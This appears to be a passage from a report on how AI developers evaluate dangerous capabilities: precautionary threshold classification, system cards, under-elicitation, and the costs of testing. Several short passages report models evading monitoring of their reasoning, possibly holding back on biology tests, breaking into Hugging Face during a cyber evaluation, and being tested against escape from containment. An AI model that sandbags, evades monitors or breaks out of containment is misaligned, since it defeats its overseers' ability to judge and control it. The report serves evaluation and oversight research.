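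The score understates what the model can do by the same amount in both cases. The decision becomes conservative because doubt now leads to more safeguards instead of fewer.

The same reasoning applies when a developer can estimate only the probability that a model has reached the threshold. Call this probability p. Let C be the cost of adding safeguards that prove unnecessary, and L the loss from omitting safeguards that were needed. Adding them is the better choice when:

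p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (C + L). If the loss is 19 times the cost, the developer should add safeguards once the probability exceeds 5%. OpenAI gives no such figure in its Frontier Governance Framework, so readers cannot tell how much doubt counts as being unable to rule something out. It also presents precautionary classification as something it has done in the past, without committing to do it every time.

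Precautionary classification depends on how well the developer estimates its own uncertainty. Suppose a developer assumes that users could add at most 25 points to a model's score of 30%. If they could actually add 40, the model would reach 70%, although the developer had ruled out anything above 55%. Weak elicitation can therefore still lead to a dangerous release, but the error has to be larger than it would without the precaution.

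In early August 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

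Before it had classified Astra as Critical, OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1, OpenAI had run more tests and concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, the paused work would have continued for several more weeks without the stricter controls.

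The precautions delayed research. On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of research workloads related to Astra and cybersecurity were still on hold. Developers are less likely to accept such delays on weak evidence, and competition adds to the pressure to avoid them. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the adjustment does not increase overall risk.

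In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report anyway, although its policy required this kind of analysis only for models that had crossed the threshold. On that requirement, Anthropic acted much as if the model had crossed it.

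Once a developer treats a threshold as crossed, safety depends on the safeguards instead of the evaluation score, and safeguards can also fail. After OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become easier to jailbreak, it had to adjust the model's refusals of high-risk requests. For an open-weight model, precautionary classification would usually mean not publishing the weights, because users can remove safeguards from their own copies.

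The problem also arises at the next threshold. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help people make known biological weapons, but it still has to judge whether the model could replace the experts needed to develop new ones. OpenAI says it is starting to prepare for a model that reaches the Critical level in biology. Until it treats a model as Critical, it needs evidence that the model falls short of that level, and low scores may understate what the model can do.

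### What recent system cards report

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often describe tests with safeguards removed, which addresses the most obvious cause of low scores. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills without the safeguards of the public product, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. Most of Anthropic's exercises with human participants for Mythos 5 used an earlier, helpful-only version.

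Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. A perfect score cannot show how much more Astra could do, but OpenAI also tested it on flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra's knowledge cutoff was April 30, so it was unlikely to have learned about these flaws in training. During testing, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days). OpenAI did not need to establish the upper limit of Astra's abilities, because it was arguing that the model had crossed the threshold.

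Task-specific fine-tuning is harder to find. OpenAI's gpt-oss study is a detailed example for biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a fine-tuning test of stealthy behaviour. Neither shows how capable the newest closed models would be in a dangerous domain after the same kind of fine-tuning.

Reporting on computing budgets is also uneven. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with using flexible token limits in cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reporting success within five attempts on some biology tasks. But most of the benchmark sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit.

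OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra shows why outside checks are useful. The blogger thezvi quotes and summarises it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI classified the model as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and, for the first time in a public release, High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's harder biology tests showed a little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while scores on the High-level tests fell slightly. But Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements in biology, and SecureBio found both gains and losses. In cybersecurity, AISI placed the model among the most capable, while Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

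A reader who saw only one of these evaluations could be wrong about the direction of change. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised the biology tests and held back, consciously or not.

That is possible, but the disagreement is not strong evidence for it, because different evaluators use different tasks and scaffolds, and AISI has found that newer models often do worse than older ones on a sizeable minority of tasks. A better test would be to fine-tune the model on similar biology tasks, or suppress its internal representations of being evaluated, and see whether its score rises. The result would not change the model's High classification, but it could affect whether OpenAI can rule out Critical.

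OpenAI used five tests of self-improvement, in two stages. In the first stage, the model has to diagnose failed research experiments and write faster programs for an OpenAI chip. The second stage covers training or improving other models. Thezvi considers these tests too limited on their own, but good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model internally. That experience could reveal abilities that a short test would miss, but outsiders have little way to check it.

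Developers sometimes add results to a model's system card after release. In late September, OpenAI (2026) added results for GPT-6 Astra on revised versions of its alignment evaluations. Publishing reruns of capability tests with newer scaffolds and larger budgets would directly show how much the original scores had understated the model's capabilities.

### What critics want changed

In his 2025 essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that developers usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, even when the scores look high. He also argues that they under-elicit their models and publish too little for outsiders to judge how much capability the evaluations miss.

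Precautionary classification has since made part of this criticism less pressing, because a company that already treats its model as dangerous in some domain does not have to explain why a high score is reassuring. The criticism still applies wherever a company claims that a model is below a threshold. To answer it, the company would have to state which result would have changed its conclusion.

When Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, it argued that predefined tests may miss new risks or be overly conservative compared with the real danger, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. These are good reasons to let evaluators replace a test, but weaker reasons for not recording a threshold shortly before running the test. Recording it then would still let evaluators use the latest methods, and would stop them from moving the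 threshold after seeing the score.

Other critics have called on developers to report results both before and after adding safeguards. Results with safeguards show what ordinary users are likely to get, but a low score may reflect refusals alone, as it did on one of the gpt-oss biology tests. Testing without safeguards shows what someone could do after bypassing them, but not how hard that would be. Readers who have both results can see how much of the safety claim depends on the safeguards.

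Developers have partly accepted this. Anthropic introduced separate Capability and Safeguards Reports in 2024 and now covers both subjects in its Risk Reports. According to The Decoder, OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would publish Safeguards Reports alongside its existing Capabilities Reports. The comparison that critics want requires a developer to run the same tasks in both conditions.

Outside review remains mostly voluntary. Anthropic says it has worked with AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR. Its policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that readers need to assess the risk. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. For a model below that threshold, Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted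 report without external review unless the trust asked for one.

### Why developers test less than they could

Cost explains some of the gap, but less in cybersecurity than in biology. At the prices in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a run of 50 million tokens would cost about $90 if it used 45 million tokens of cached input, 4 million of new input and 1 million of output. Five such runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $32,000. A large developer can easily afford that, and may pay less than the public prices when it uses its own computing. A laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices costs far more and takes months.

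Time is a more serious constraint. Anthropic originally had to repeat its evaluations every three months, and found that this made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It once missed the deadline by three days because staff were improving their elicitation, and later lengthened the interval to six months. Competition can also shorten the time before a release. In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its new safety requirements were slowing releases, and it could use any extra time for elicitation.

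Secrecy limits how much outsiders can check. Anthropic lists legal duties, trade secrets, privacy and public safety among its reasons for redacting Risk Reports. Some of these reasons are strong, because a detailed account of how a model solved a dangerous biology task could help an attacker, and published test questions may end up in the training data of later models. But knowing the token budget or number of attempts used in an evaluation would help an attacker very little, so developers could publish these without much risk.

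The most thorough tests can also be dangerous. To find out how much harm a model could do, evaluators may have to remove its refusals or train it to attack computers. Someone could then steal the modified model, or it could act outside the test. OpenAI disclosed that the models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cyber evaluation with their cyber refusals reduced. A developer that tested only the version that refuses would be safer during the test but would learn less about the worst case.

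Better containment lets evaluators run these tests more safely, but it requires more computing. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and it tests the isolated environment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. The Next Web reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs.
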